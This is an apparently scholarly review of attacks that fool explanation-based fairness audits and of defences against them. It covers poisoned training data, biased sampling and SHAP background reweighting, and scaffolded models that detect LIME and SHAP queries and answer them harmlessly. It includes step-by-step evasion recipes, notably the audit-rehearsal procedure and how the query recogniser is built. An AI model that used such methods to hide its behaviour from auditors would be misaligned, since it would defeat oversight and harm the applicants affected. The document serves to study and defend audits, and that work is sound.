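Holding the categorical features fixed matters more for discrimination audits, because occupation, marital status and type of housing are all categorical. The paper omits Adult and COMPAS, two datasets common in fairness research, because most of their features are categorical. It suggests that the genetic search could change category codes by whole numbers, but does not test this. The 2024 rerun also kept to datasets with only continuous features.

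### Poisoning the training data to change an explanation

In this attack, the developer alters the data only after training, so the model keeps its accuracy. Some later papers mistakenly describe it as an attack on the training data, including *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) and *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). Artelt and colleagues add that altering so many training examples might make the model less accurate and that nobody had measured this, but this criticism does not apply to data altered after training.

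Little research exists on attacks that poison the training data to change an explanation. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek has a category for poisoning in training, but the three works in it all target fairness metrics. One adds examples to the training data so that the model discriminates against a group. The lack of research is understandable if the attacker is the company, because it already controls the model and retraining would change the decisions it wants to keep. Poisoning the training data makes more sense for an outsider who can contribute examples but can't alter the model or the audit.

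Zhang, Gao and Su (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, poison training data to change the explanations of chosen individual predictions. They tested the method on two real datasets. Such an attack could mislead one patient's doctor, but it provides little evidence about whether a few poisoned examples could distort a PD plot for the whole population.

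Artelt and colleagues attack counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose a model accepts everyone who earns at least 40,000. An applicant who earns 38,000 would be told to earn 2,000 more. The attacker takes the records of rejected applicants who earn slightly less than 40,000, raises their incomes to just above it, labels them as rejections and adds them to the training data. The retrained model may then require 42,000, so the same applicant would be told to earn 4,000 more.

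The researchers tried this on three datasets, three kinds of model and four methods of generating the explanations. For two of the methods, poisoning at 10% raised the typical size of the required change in all nine combinations of dataset and model. A third method, which looks for realistic counterfactuals, needed 20%. FACE, which looks for a path of feasible steps, was the most resistant. The attack on it failed in three of the nine combinations even at 40%. The poisoning also lowered the models' accuracy, most when it targeted everyone.

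The attack could also widen the difference between what two groups, such as men and women, had to change. But in all these cases the explanation correctly describes the retrained model, so the applicant on 38,000 does need 4,000 more. The attack can therefore harm applicants through the model, whereas the company in the heart-attack audit hides what its model does.

Artelt and colleagues also ran two standard outlier detectors on the poisoned training data. The detectors were often reasonably precise, but they found a smaller share of the poisoned examples than random guessing would have. Auditors who screen a file for suspicious rows may therefore miss many poisoned ones, although this experiment tested added training examples rather than edited explanation data.

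Explanations can also help detect poisoning. *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) compares feature effects before and after poisoning in a model that predicts strategies from agents' positions on a grid. With 100 test samples, the change was significant when 30% of the data were false (p = 0.0005). The paper claims significant differences at every level of poisoning, but its own result for 20% is not significant (p = 0.26). The method also needs a clean model for comparison, which an auditor would not normally have.

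### Accumulated local effects and permutation importance

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek proposed ALE plots as the next target in 2021, but there still seems to be no published attack that poisons data to change one. The 2024 rerun did not include one. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) tested six attacks on explanations in cybersecurity, including the genetic attack on SHAP, but none targets PD plots, ALE plots or permutation importance.

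The genetic search could attack an ALE plot with little modification, since it only needs a loss to minimise. The attacker would have an extra option, because editing the plotted feature's column moves rows between intervals and so changes which rows the method averages. However, auditors would rarely use an ALE plot for a feature such as sex, because categories can't be divided into short intervals.

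Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues found a different weakness in ALE plots. They added random noise to the weights of trained neural networks for six datasets, one layer after another, starting from the output. This can ruin a model's predictions, so a faithful explanation should change a lot. PD and conditional dependence plots changed, but in many cases the ALE plots changed far less. An ALE plot might therefore look steady under an attack because it responds weakly even to changes in the model.

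No one seems to have published a data attack on permutation importance either, but the lender's original trick would work on it. If the company raises all the recorded incomes to 40,000 or more, shuffling the sex column changes none of the scores. The ratio of the errors before and after shuffling is then exactly 1, as if the model did not use sex. Permutation importance also requires the true outcomes, such as who repaid a loan, so a company that supplies the file can falsify that column too.

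## Choosing a misleading background set for SHAP

The attacks on PD plots alter the company's records, so anyone who holds the originals can expose the changes. A company can avoid that risk by sending the auditor only true records and choosing which ones to send. SHAP is easy to manipulate this way because the auditor may average over a background set of only 100 or 200 rows. This attack builds on two earlier ones, one that picked true rows to fake a fairness metric and another that edited the data behind SHAP.

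### Faking the gap between groups

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) considers a decision-maker who publishes part of a dataset, with the decisions, as evidence of fairness. Anyone can compute the demographic parity gap on the published rows, and the decision-maker wants that gap to be close to zero even though the gap in the full data is large.

The crude way is to sort the records into four bins (accepted men, rejected men, accepted women and rejected women) and draw as many from each bin as a fair dataset would contain. This tends to distort the other features. If the model accepts people with high incomes, a sample with extra accepted women will make women look richer than they are, and someone who knows the real incomes may notice.

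Stealthily biased sampling fixes the number of rows from each bin in the same way. Among all the ways of filling the bins, it then looks for the one that keeps the features closest to the original data. Fukuchi and colleagues measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving weight between rows:

W(μ, ν) = min Σ π_ij × d(x_i, x_j), summed over all pairs of rows i and j.

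Here π_ij is the amount of weight moved between rows i and j, d is the distance between them, and the minimum runs over every plan that turns μ into ν. Unlike total variation distance, this accounts for how far the weight moves, so adding one cent to every income gives a distance of one cent.

In the paper's main synthetic example, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender accepts members of one group if they earn more than 0.3 and members of the other if they earn more than 0.5, so the acceptance rates are 70% and 50%. To show 60% for both, the lender needs a sample with more accepted people from the disadvantaged group. The smallest change that achieves this is to leave out some who earn just under 0.5 and include more who earn just over it.

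Fukuchi and colleagues used this method 100 times, each time drawing 200 rows from 1,000. The gap fell from 0.2 to below 0.1. Their detector compared the incomes in each sample with those in 200 independent records, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each income, this test compares the share of rows at or below it in the two datasets, then takes the largest difference. The detector flagged about 5% of the biased samples, the same rate at which it should flag honest ones.

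The small samples explain much of this. Raising a group's acceptance rate from 50% to 60% moves a tenth of the group across the 0.5 line, so the two curves must differ by 0.1 at that point, whichever rows the lender picks. With about 100 members of the group in each dataset, the test detects only differences of about 0.19 or more. It would need about 370 in each to detect a difference of 0.1.

The paper also reports experiments on two real datasets, COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida and their risk scores) and Adult (US census records). The researchers selected 2,000 rows from each. On COMPAS, when they set the share of defendants rated as medium or high risk to 60% for both races, the selected rows were as close to a set of held-out records as an honest random sample was. They compared distances because the available tests for data with many features were too weak. Their detector also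 did not have the decisions for the held-out records, and anyone with those decisions could have calculated the true gap directly.

Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, attacked SHAP with a genetic search like the one used against PD plots. According to their later survey, the experiments used boosted trees on heart-disease and apartment data, and the attack worked on explanations of single predictions as well as global ones. However, the edited rows do not describe real people.

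Laberge and colleagues combined the two ideas. In their scenario, a company leaves every row of data unaltered, as in stealthily biased sampling, but tries to manipulate the explanation. It must leave the demographic parity gap unchanged because the auditor already knows it.

### Dividing the gap among the features

Write φ_i(f, x, z) for the Shapley value of feature i when SHAP explains the case x against the single baseline z. The global Shapley value is the average over all the cases to explain, F, and all the background rows, B:

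Φ_i(f, F, B) = average of φ_i(f, x, z) over x in F and z in B.

For each pair, the values of all the features add up to f(x) − f(z). Averaging both sides over all pairs gives

Σ Φ_i(f, F, B) = (mean of f over F) − (mean of f over B).

If F contains the women and B the men, the right-hand side is the gap in mean scores. For the lender in the first section, it is 0.48 − 0.78 = −0.30. The model takes 0.4 off a woman's score if she earns less than 40,000 and nothing otherwise, so there are four kinds of pair:

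| Woman's income | Man's income | Share of pairs | Shapley value of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 24% | −0.4 |
| Low | High | 36% | −0.2 |
| High | Low | 16% | −0.2 |
| High | High | 24% | 0 |

The weighted average is −0.20, which leaves −0.10 for income. The first section attributed 0.24 of the gap to sex by giving the women the scores that men with their incomes would get. SHAP also counts how much being a woman would lower the score at the men's incomes, which is 0.16, so it attributes 0.20 to sex, halfway between the two.

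An auditor who saw a value of −0.20 for sex would conclude that most of the gap comes from the model's direct use of sex. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, the company would have to keep the model off the market. A value close to zero would support the company's defence that the women in its files earn less.

### One coefficient for each background row

The company can calculate the average in two steps. For each man z_j in its data, it first averages the Shapley value of sex over all the women in the sample. Call the result his coefficient, c_j. The global value is then

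Φ_sex = Σ ω_j × c_j,

where ω_j is the weight of man j in the background set. With an honest random draw, every man has the same weight. The company can calculate all the coefficients in advance and give more weight to men with small ones.

For the lender, each man with a low income has a coefficient of −0.32 and each man with a high income has −0.12. If the company sent only high-earning men, the value for sex would shrink from −0.20 to −0.12. But these men all score 0.9, and the auditor already has a list of every man's score, which shows that 40% score 0.6. A man's score determines his coefficient in this model, so the company can't change the mix of coefficients without also changing the mix of scores.

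A more complicated model gives the company more ways to choose a misleading background set. Suppose good savings can make up for a low income, and the model lowers women's scores only when their income is low. One man might score 0.8 because of his savings and another because of his income. Comparing women with the first man would give sex a larger Shapley value than comparing them with the second, even though the auditor's list shows 0.8 for both men.

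Now suppose that the background data contain four men:

| Row | Coefficient for sex | Score | Honest weight | Company's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.8 | ¼ | 0 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.6 | ¼ | 0 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.8 | ¼ | ½ |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | ¼ | ½ |

Equal weights give sex a value of −0.20. If the company uses only rows 3 and 4, the value shrinks by three quarters, to −0.05. In both cases, half of the scores are 0.8 and half are 0.6.

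The total stays the same, so the other features must make up the difference. If the women's average score is 0.40, the gap is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30. With honest weights, sex accounts for −0.20 and everything else for −0.10. With the company's weights, sex accounts for −0.05 and everything else for −0.25. The auditor can confirm that the values add up to the known gap and reproduce them with the standard SHAP software.

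### Finding the weights

With thousands of rows, few of them will have exactly the same score, so the company has to trade a smaller value for sex against a visible change in the scores. Laberge and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

β × Σ ω_j × c_j + λ × W(B, B_ω).

β is the sign of the honest value. It is −1 here, which makes the first term positive. W(B, B_ω) is the Wasserstein distance between the honest and the reweighted background, and λ sets how much that distance matters. Fukuchi and colleagues measured the distance between people's features. Laberge and colleagues measure it between scores, because their auditor has a complete list of scores but not of features.

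In the four-row example, moving weight from row 1 to row 3 adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance, since both rows have a score of 0.8. The same is true of moving weight from row 2 to row 4. The company could bring the value for sex to 0 by using row 4 alone, but that would move half of the weight from a score of 0.8 to 0.6, a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The objective would then be 0.1 × λ, compared with 0.05 for rows 3 and 4 together. The company will therefore use both rows if λ is above 0.5 and only row 4 if it is below.

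Laberge and colleagues solve the general problem as a minimum-cost flow, the standard problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest total cost. The network has two copies of the set of men. Weight flows from a source to the first copy, and each unit that passes through man j costs β × c_j. Moving a unit from a man in the first copy to a man in the second costs λ times the difference between their scores. Every man in the second copy must receive exactly one unit. Man j's weight ω_j is the share of the total flow that passes through him in the first copy.

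Their stated running time for N men grows as N^2.5, so for the two largest datasets they averaged the weights from five random subsets of 2,000 men. The problem is easier than this suggests, because nothing in the formula limits how much weight one man can carry. The company can therefore look for the substitute that gives the lowest total for each man separately. With λ = 1, the total for row 1 is 0.40 if the company keeps it, 0.50 if it substitutes row 2, 0.10 for row 3, and 0 + 0.2 = 0.20 for row 4, so row 3 is the best choice. Comparing every pair of men takes about N² steps, which an ordinary computer can do for all the datasets in the paper.

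Stealthily biased sampling doesn't split up in this way, because it also has to put the right number of rows in each bin. Yamamoto and Hara (2025), in *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, describe the original method as suitable only for small datasets. They replace its distance with one that is faster to compute, and on large datasets their version was about ten times as fast with equally good results. An auditor therefore can't rely on a dataset's size to prevent the attack.

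The company doesn't know in advance which λ will get past the auditor, so it rehearses the audit:

1. Draw the women's rows honestly and calculate every man's coefficient.
2. Start with a large λ, which keeps the weights almost equal, and calculate the weights.
3. Draw 100 background sets with these weights and run the auditor's tests on each.
4. If the tests flag fewer than 10 of the 100 and the value for sex is the smallest so far, keep the weights.
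5. Lower λ and repeat.
6. Draw one background set with the best weights and send it.

A company could also draw honest background sets repeatedly and send the one that gives the value closest to zero. This rarely achieves much. In the four-row example, the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.16, so the average over 200 random rows has a standard deviation of only 0.011. The best of 10,000 honest draws would probably give around −0.16, while reweighting gives −0.05.

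### The auditor's two tests

When the sample arrives, the auditor queries the model on each row and checks whether the scores look like a random draw from the complete list. Laberge and colleagues provide two tests for this, and the auditor applies both tests to the men's scores and to the women's.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the company's scores with an equally large sample that the auditor draws from the list. The Wald test looks only at the mean and calculates

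(mean score in the sample − mean score on the list) / (σ / √M),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the list and M is the number of rows in the sample. For an honest sample, the result is usually between −2 and 2.

Running four tests at the 5% level would raise too many false alarms, so the auditor divides 5% by four and objects if any p-value is below 1.25%. The false alarm rate was between 3.8% and 5.0% across 1,000 honest samples for each kind of model and dataset.

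Suppose the company sends 200 background rows drawn from rows 3 and 4 of the example. Their scores have the same distribution as an honest sample's, so both tests will flag them no more often. Sending 2,000 or 20,000 rows would make no difference. If the company had used only row 4, the mean would be 0.6 instead of 0.7. That is 14 standard errors from the expected value, so the Wald test would detect the manipulation.

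With realistic data, the manipulated scores will differ a little from the honest ones, so a more sensitive test would help. The auditor could strengthen the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test by comparing the company's rows with the whole list, which is available, instead of a random sample. With 200 rows on each side, the curves must differ by about 0.16 for the test to detect the manipulation. Against a long complete list, a difference of about 0.11 would be enough. The company would then have to choose a larger λ, but it could still swap men who have the same score.

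### What 46 attacks achieved

Laberge and colleagues first tried the attack on artificial hiring data for a job that involves heavy lifting. Past decisions depended only on height and muscle mass, but men were hired 73% of the time and women 11%. A model trained on such data can learn to use sex as a shortcut. With 100 background rows, the attack considerably reduced the SHAP value for sex, and the auditor did not detect it.

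They then ran 46 attacks with 200 rows on four real datasets, COMPAS, Adult, Marketing and Communities. The models were random forests, boosted trees and, on COMPAS and Adult, neural networks. Marketing records whether customers of a Portuguese bank opened a term deposit, and Communities records whether violent crime in US communities is above or below the median.

| Dataset | Records | Sensitive feature | Size of the gap | Median reduction in the feature's value |
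|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Race | 0.11–0.12 | About 90% |
| Marketing | 41,175 | Age 30–60 or not | 0.10–0.11 | About 90% |
| Adult | 48,842 | Gender | 0.19–0.20 | About 50% |
| Communities | 1,994 | At least 90% white or not | 0.50–0.54 | About 50% |

Results varied by model. The best attacks on Adult and Communities achieved reductions of about 90%. The two datasets with the smaller reductions also have the larger gaps, but four datasets are too few to tell whether gaps and reductions are related.

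The paper sets no limit below which an auditor would approve a model, so it is hard to say how large a reduction the company needs. Halving a value may be enough if the auditor mainly looks at the ranking. In one attack on Adult, gender went from having the most negative value of all the features to having the sixth most negative.

The tests consistently failed to detect the fraud, which is less surprising given that the company had already run the same tests and rejected any weights that they flagged in 10% or more of the rehearsals. The reductions are more informative because they show how much the company can gain while staying below that limit.

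On every dataset, the search for weights reduced the values more than the genetic search did, and more than repeatedly drawing honest samples for the same length of time (30 to 180 seconds). The auditor's tests soon caught the genetic search's edited data on Marketing and Communities. They caught it less often on Adult, but the largest reductions there were about 15% even after two and a half hours. Laberge and colleagues suspect that the number of features limits the genetic search, because edits that ignore the correlations between many columns produce unrealistic people, whose scores are unpredictable.

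The comparison is somewhat unfair to the genetic search, which had no penalty for changing the distribution of scores. Adding the Wasserstein distance to its loss would probably make the manipulation harder to detect, although it would still use made-up records of people.

### Limits of the attack

The main version of the attack hides one sensitive feature. In the Adult dataset, marital status and family relationship also carry information about gender, so an auditor might object if the model relied on any of the three. Laberge and colleagues tried to shrink all three SHAP values together by summing their coefficients. In preliminary tests on six models, two of the values shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. When the company hides three features, it has fewer harmless features to which it can attribute the model's predictions.

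The attack also works only on "interventional" SHAP, the shortcut that treats features as independent. Most of the SHAP library uses this shortcut. The main exception is the method for tree-based models when the user supplies no background data, but that method needs the trees themselves, which an auditor with only black-box access doesn't have.

A simple check could expose the published version of the attack. The company draws the women's rows honestly, so the auditor can change "woman" to "man" in each of those rows and see how much the scores rise. For the lender, the average rise would be 0.24, regardless of which men the company had put in the background set. This is the calculation behind a PD plot, restricted to the women. A company that expected this check could also bias the choice of women, but it would then have to make both explanations misleading with the same rows.

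The auditor could also look for repeated rows. The formula can give a large share of the weight to a few men who are useful to the attack, and the company draws its background set with replacement, so the same man may appear several times. In the four-row example, each of the two men would appear about 100 times in a set of 200. The repetition would be less extreme in real data, and the company could cap each man's weight, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. Fukuchi and colleagues include such a cap, but Laberge and colleagues don't.

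The company's greatest advantage is that the auditor has everyone's score but has the other features only for people in the sample. In the savings example, the men in the background set would have higher incomes than the men in the company's files. The auditor can't detect this without the files or independent data on applicants' incomes.

### Stronger tests since 2023

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* gives the checking party much more information. It adds a supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court's expert, that can demand the full dataset and compare the company's sample with it. The authority runs seven tests based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the Wasserstein distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy. Some tests compare only the decisions and the sensitive feature, while others also compare all the remaining features.

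The attacks in this paper target a fairness metric, the disparate impact ratio, and not SHAP. The ratio divides the acceptance rate of the less favoured group by that of the other, and regulators often require at least 0.8. The researchers looked for the highest ratio that a company could show without failing any of the seven tests, using samples of 10% or 20% of the data:

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
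|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On the first four datasets, no attack brought the ratio near the 0.8 threshold. On Income and Travel time, the models were already fairly close to it, so the company had to change little. On Bank fraud, only about 1% of cases are positive, and a few well-chosen rows can shift the ratio a lot. On every dataset, doubling the sample either lowered the best ratio the company could reach undetected or prevented any improvement. The paper recommends large samples as the most effective protection.

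The researchers also applied the tests to stealthily biased sampling on Adult. Five of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests, and the highest ratio among those five was 0.47. Fukuchi and colleagues had found the method very hard to detect on the same dataset, but their detector had no decisions for its reference records. The comparison also disadvantages the method, which is designed to reach perfect parity and cannot be set to make a smaller, safer improvement. A company needs only one sample that passes, so five in 10,000 would suffice if a ratio of 0.47 were high enough for its purposes.

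Each of these tests has a 5% false alarm rate, and failing any one of them counts as manipulation, so an honest company could fail as often as 35% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because the tests overlap. Laberge and colleagues' auditor avoids the higher rate by dividing the 5% among the tests, which makes each one less sensitive.

Nobody seems to have run the seven tests against the attack on SHAP, and Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists it among the attacks without a defence. The tests that compare only decisions and the sensitive feature would probably miss it, since the attack tries to preserve the scores within each group. Tests that include the other features are more likely to catch it, because the company must pick some kinds of men more often than others to change the value for sex. The Kullback-Leibler test on all the features would catch the genetic attack, since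 the divergence becomes infinite if the sample contains even one row that isn't in the original data. Laberge and colleagues' method picks rows only from the original data, so the authority would have to notice that some kinds of people appear too often. That takes a large sample when the data have many features, and the audits in their experiments used 200 rows.

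## Models that answer LIME and SHAP queries differently from real cases

An auditor who collects the background rows independently prevents a company from picking a misleading background set, but the company can still cheat by building a model that treats the audit's queries differently from real cases. The scaffolded models that Slack and colleagues built in 2020 discriminate against real applicants but give harmless scores to the unrealistic rows that LIME and SHAP generate. The same trick works on PD plots.

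### How the model switches rules

A scaffolded model e contains two rules and chooses between them:

e(x) = f(x) if x comes from the distribution of real cases,
e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased rule that the company wants to use, and ψ is the harmless rule that it wants the auditor to find. The company doesn't know the exact distribution of real cases, so it trains a separate classifier, the recogniser, to judge each row:

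1. Take a sample of real cases and label them "real".
2. Alter copies of these cases in the same way as the explanation method. For LIME, Slack and colleagues added random noise to every feature. For SHAP, they replaced a random subset of features with values from the background set.
3. Label the copies "query", except for any that match a real case.
4. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. The paper used a random forest of 100 trees.

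The copies are easy to spot because the alterations ignore the relationships between columns. When the researchers compressed real rows and LIME-style copies into two dimensions, the two groups looked very different.

The company needs to know which explanation method the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing how LIME measures distance, or how quickly its weights fall with distance, made no difference. The company had built its model for a SHAP background set of 10 rows, each the centre of a cluster of similar cases, but SHAP was no harder to fool with 5 or 15 rows.

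### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues gave their models extreme, biased rules. The rule for COMPAS rated every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. The rule for Communities and Crime used only the share of white residents, and the rule for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, used only gender.

The harmless rule used a decoy, a feature meant to take the sensitive feature's place in the explanation. On COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoy was a new column of random zeros and ones, and the rule predicted whatever value was in that column. A second version had two such columns and predicted 1 if exactly one of them was 1. On German Credit, the decoy was an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

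The researchers held back a tenth of each dataset, explained the model's decision on every held-back case, and counted how often a feature other than the sensitive one ranked first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the SHAP version of the scaffolded model made the same decision as the biased rule on these real cases.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with the biased rule (SHAP version) |
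|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

The attack on LIME almost always worked. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. When the attack used two decoys, they were the top two features in nearly every explanation. The LIME version also made the same decision as the biased rule on every real case.

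These explanations each describe one decision, but an auditor who averages them over a dataset gets a misleading global explanation too.

### Why SHAP is harder to fool

The attack on SHAP makes the model follow the biased rule less closely on real cases, because the model applies the harmless decoy rule whenever the recogniser misclassifies a real case as a query. A random decoy agrees with the biased rule about half the time by chance, so 25% disagreement on Communities and Crime suggests that the recogniser misclassified about half of the real communities. The same reasoning suggests that it misclassified about 18% of defendants on COMPAS.

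This drawback can be smaller. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, reran the attack with 20 cluster centres. Their SHAP models agreed with the biased rule on 83% of real cases in German Credit, 91% to 93% in COMPAS and 97% to 99% in Communities and Crime. Averaged over real cases and queries, their recognisers were right about 99% of the time for LIME but only 71% to 85% for SHAP. The lower accuracy for SHAP makes sense because a SHAP query keeps some of the real person's values, and a row with only one or two replaced values can look ordinary.

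Two decoys work less well than one because SHAP's values must add up to the prediction's difference from the average, a property that Slack and colleagues call local accuracy. When no single feature explains that difference, SHAP spreads it over several.

As a rough calculation, suppose the average prediction is 0.5, so each prediction of 0 or 1 differs from it by 0.5. SHAP divides this difference among the features. Under the harmless rule, a single decoy gets the whole 0.5, while two decoys get 0.25 each because knowing only one of them reveals nothing about the prediction. Under the biased rule, race gets 0.5. If the recogniser misses a share q of the queries, those queries get the biased rule and race ends up with 0.5 × q. A single decoy gets 0.5 × (1 − q), so race ranks first only if q is above one half. Two decoys get 0.25 × (1 − q) each, so race ranks first once q is above one third.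 LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to a fixed total, so both decoys can have large ones.

Slack and colleagues also trained recognisers of varying quality on COMPAS. They scored each from 0 to 1 using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged rows that are queries and the share of queries that the recogniser flags. LIME was resistant to attacks with weak recognisers but very vulnerable once the F1 score passed 0.8. The attack began to work on SHAP at about 0.45, but its effect grew gradually, and it hid race completely only when the recogniser was very accurate.

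### What a scaffolded model does to the gap

The simplest fairness test would expose the models in these experiments. If a model rates all African American defendants, and nobody else, as high risk, the demographic parity gap is 1, the largest possible. That gap would also make the explanation look absurd, because a random column unrelated to race cannot produce a difference between races. A real company would want a decoy that plausibly explains the gap, as income does for the lender.

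The lender could then fool even an auditor who uses SHAP to divide the gap among features. Suppose its model has twelve features, the recogniser is perfect, and the harmless rule gives women the same scores as men with the same income. The auditor explains the women's scores using the men as the background set. SHAP queries the model on each woman's real row, each man's real row, and many mixtures of the two. The model applies the biased rule to the real rows, so the gap is still −0.30, but it applies the harmless rule to the mixtures, under which income accounts for −0.06 and sex for nothing.

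The other −0.24 appears only at the last step, when SHAP has changed all twelve of the man's features to the woman's and the row becomes a real case. Each feature comes last in one twelfth of the orders, so each gets −0.02 of this. Sex therefore gets −0.02 in total instead of −0.20, income gets −0.08, and the other ten features get −0.02 each. The values still add up to −0.30. An attentive auditor might wonder why ten features have exactly the same effect, but an imperfect recogniser would make the values less uniform, while probably attributing more of the gap to sex.

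### Later attacks

Mia and Pritom tested scaffolding on more ordinary models in 2025. They used four datasets from cybersecurity (phishing sites, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops) and four models, including logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks. They trained one model with a chosen "protected" feature and one without it, and the scaffolded model switched between these two instead of using a one-feature rule. They also trained a single recogniser on both LIME-style and SHAP-style queries, so the company would not have to guess which method the auditor would use.

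The attack worked for every dataset and model. In the shop data, the protected feature was whether a site's domain was young. For one of the original neural networks, LIME always ranked this feature third, but after the attack it dropped out of the top five. SHAP ranked it first in more than 60% of cases before the attack and lower afterward.

The scaffolded models were about as accurate as the originals, but two equally accurate models can still disagree about many individuals. On the intrusion data, the recogniser flagged about 9% of the test rows as queries, so the predictions for those rows came from the model without the protected feature.

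A related attack targets counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected person what to change. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks for which the required changes looked about equally large for two groups. A small, secret alteration to the favoured group's inputs then made their required changes much smaller. With one standard search method on Communities and Crime, the average size of the required changes was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other group, but the secret alteration cut the other group's figure to 1.8. With three other methods, the alteration reduced the size by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. These networks need no recogniser, because training shapes where the search for a counterfactual ends. An auditor who uses unaltered data will find that the two groups need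 changes of similar size.

*The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes scaffolding as an early attack and turns to methods that shuffle a model's scores or rankings without changing the input data or the model's internals. In Mia and Pritom's phishing experiment, one version of shuffling moved the protected feature from second place to the bottom of SHAP's ranking, although two other versions left its importance visible. Shuffling doesn't depend on unrealistic queries, so making the queries realistic would probably not stop it.

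### Checking answers against nearby real cases

A scaffolded model contradicts itself. It rejects real low-earning women but accepts similar made-up ones. Carmichael and Scheirer use these contradictions to detect the attack. Their method, KNN-CAD, gives each of the model's answers a score for how well it fits the model's decisions on similar real cases:

1. Collect real cases independently of the company, submit them to the model and record its decisions.
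2. Submit the row to be checked, record the decision, and find the 15 real cases nearest to it.
3. Divide these neighbours into those with the same decision as the row and those with the opposite decision.
4. Measure the distance to the farthest neighbour in each group, and calculate

score = d_opposite / (d_opposite + d_same).

Low scores are suspicious. The score is 0 if all the neighbours have the opposite decision to the row, and 1 if they all have the same decision, in which case d_opposite counts as infinite.

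Suppose LIME makes an altered copy of a low-earning woman's application and the harmless rule accepts it. Of the fifteen nearest real applicants, fourteen are women whom the model rejected, the farthest at a distance of 1, and one is a man whom it accepted, at a distance of 4. The score is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the model had rejected the copy, the score would have been 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

Using the farthest neighbour means, oddly, that the number of neighbours in each group doesn't matter. If the accepted man were at a distance of 0.25, the acceptance would score 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, even though fourteen of the fifteen neighbours contradict it. Carmichael and Scheirer also tried other ways of summarising the distances, which separated honest from scaffolded models about equally well.

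#### Detecting the attack

To check a whole model, the auditor sets aside a tenth of the real cases, runs LIME or SHAP on them, and scores both these cases and the queries made from them. The paper compares the areas under the two cumulative distributions of scores. Because scores run from 0 to 1, each area is one minus the average score, so the difference between the areas is the real cases' average minus the queries' average. A large difference means that the model treats queries differently from real cases.

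| Dataset | LIME, honest model | LIME, scaffolded model | SHAP, honest model | SHAP, scaffolded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

"Honest" here means a model that applies the biased rule to every input and hides nothing.

For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 catches every attack without a false alarm. For LIME, the threshold must lie between 0.11 and 0.12 to do the same. Most LIME figures have standard deviations of 0.01 or 0.02, so that range is no wider than the ordinary variation between runs. The researchers also found the range after seeing the results for both kinds of model. An auditor with a new dataset would not know where to set the threshold, so the evidence that attacks on LIME can be detected is much weaker than these error-free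 results suggest.

#### Repairing the explanation

An auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation. The auditor discards every query that scores below a threshold (0.75 under the paper's settings), generates replacements until enough queries pass, and fits the explanation to those queries.

Carmichael and Scheirer scored each explanation by the rank correlation between its ordering of the features and an ideal ordering that puts the features the model actually uses first. Even honest explanations score low, so the differences between columns matter more than the scores themselves.

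| Dataset and method | No attack | Attack | Attack, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME, one decoy | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS, LIME, two decoys | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS, SHAP, one decoy | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| German Credit, SHAP | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME, one decoy | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP, one decoy | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

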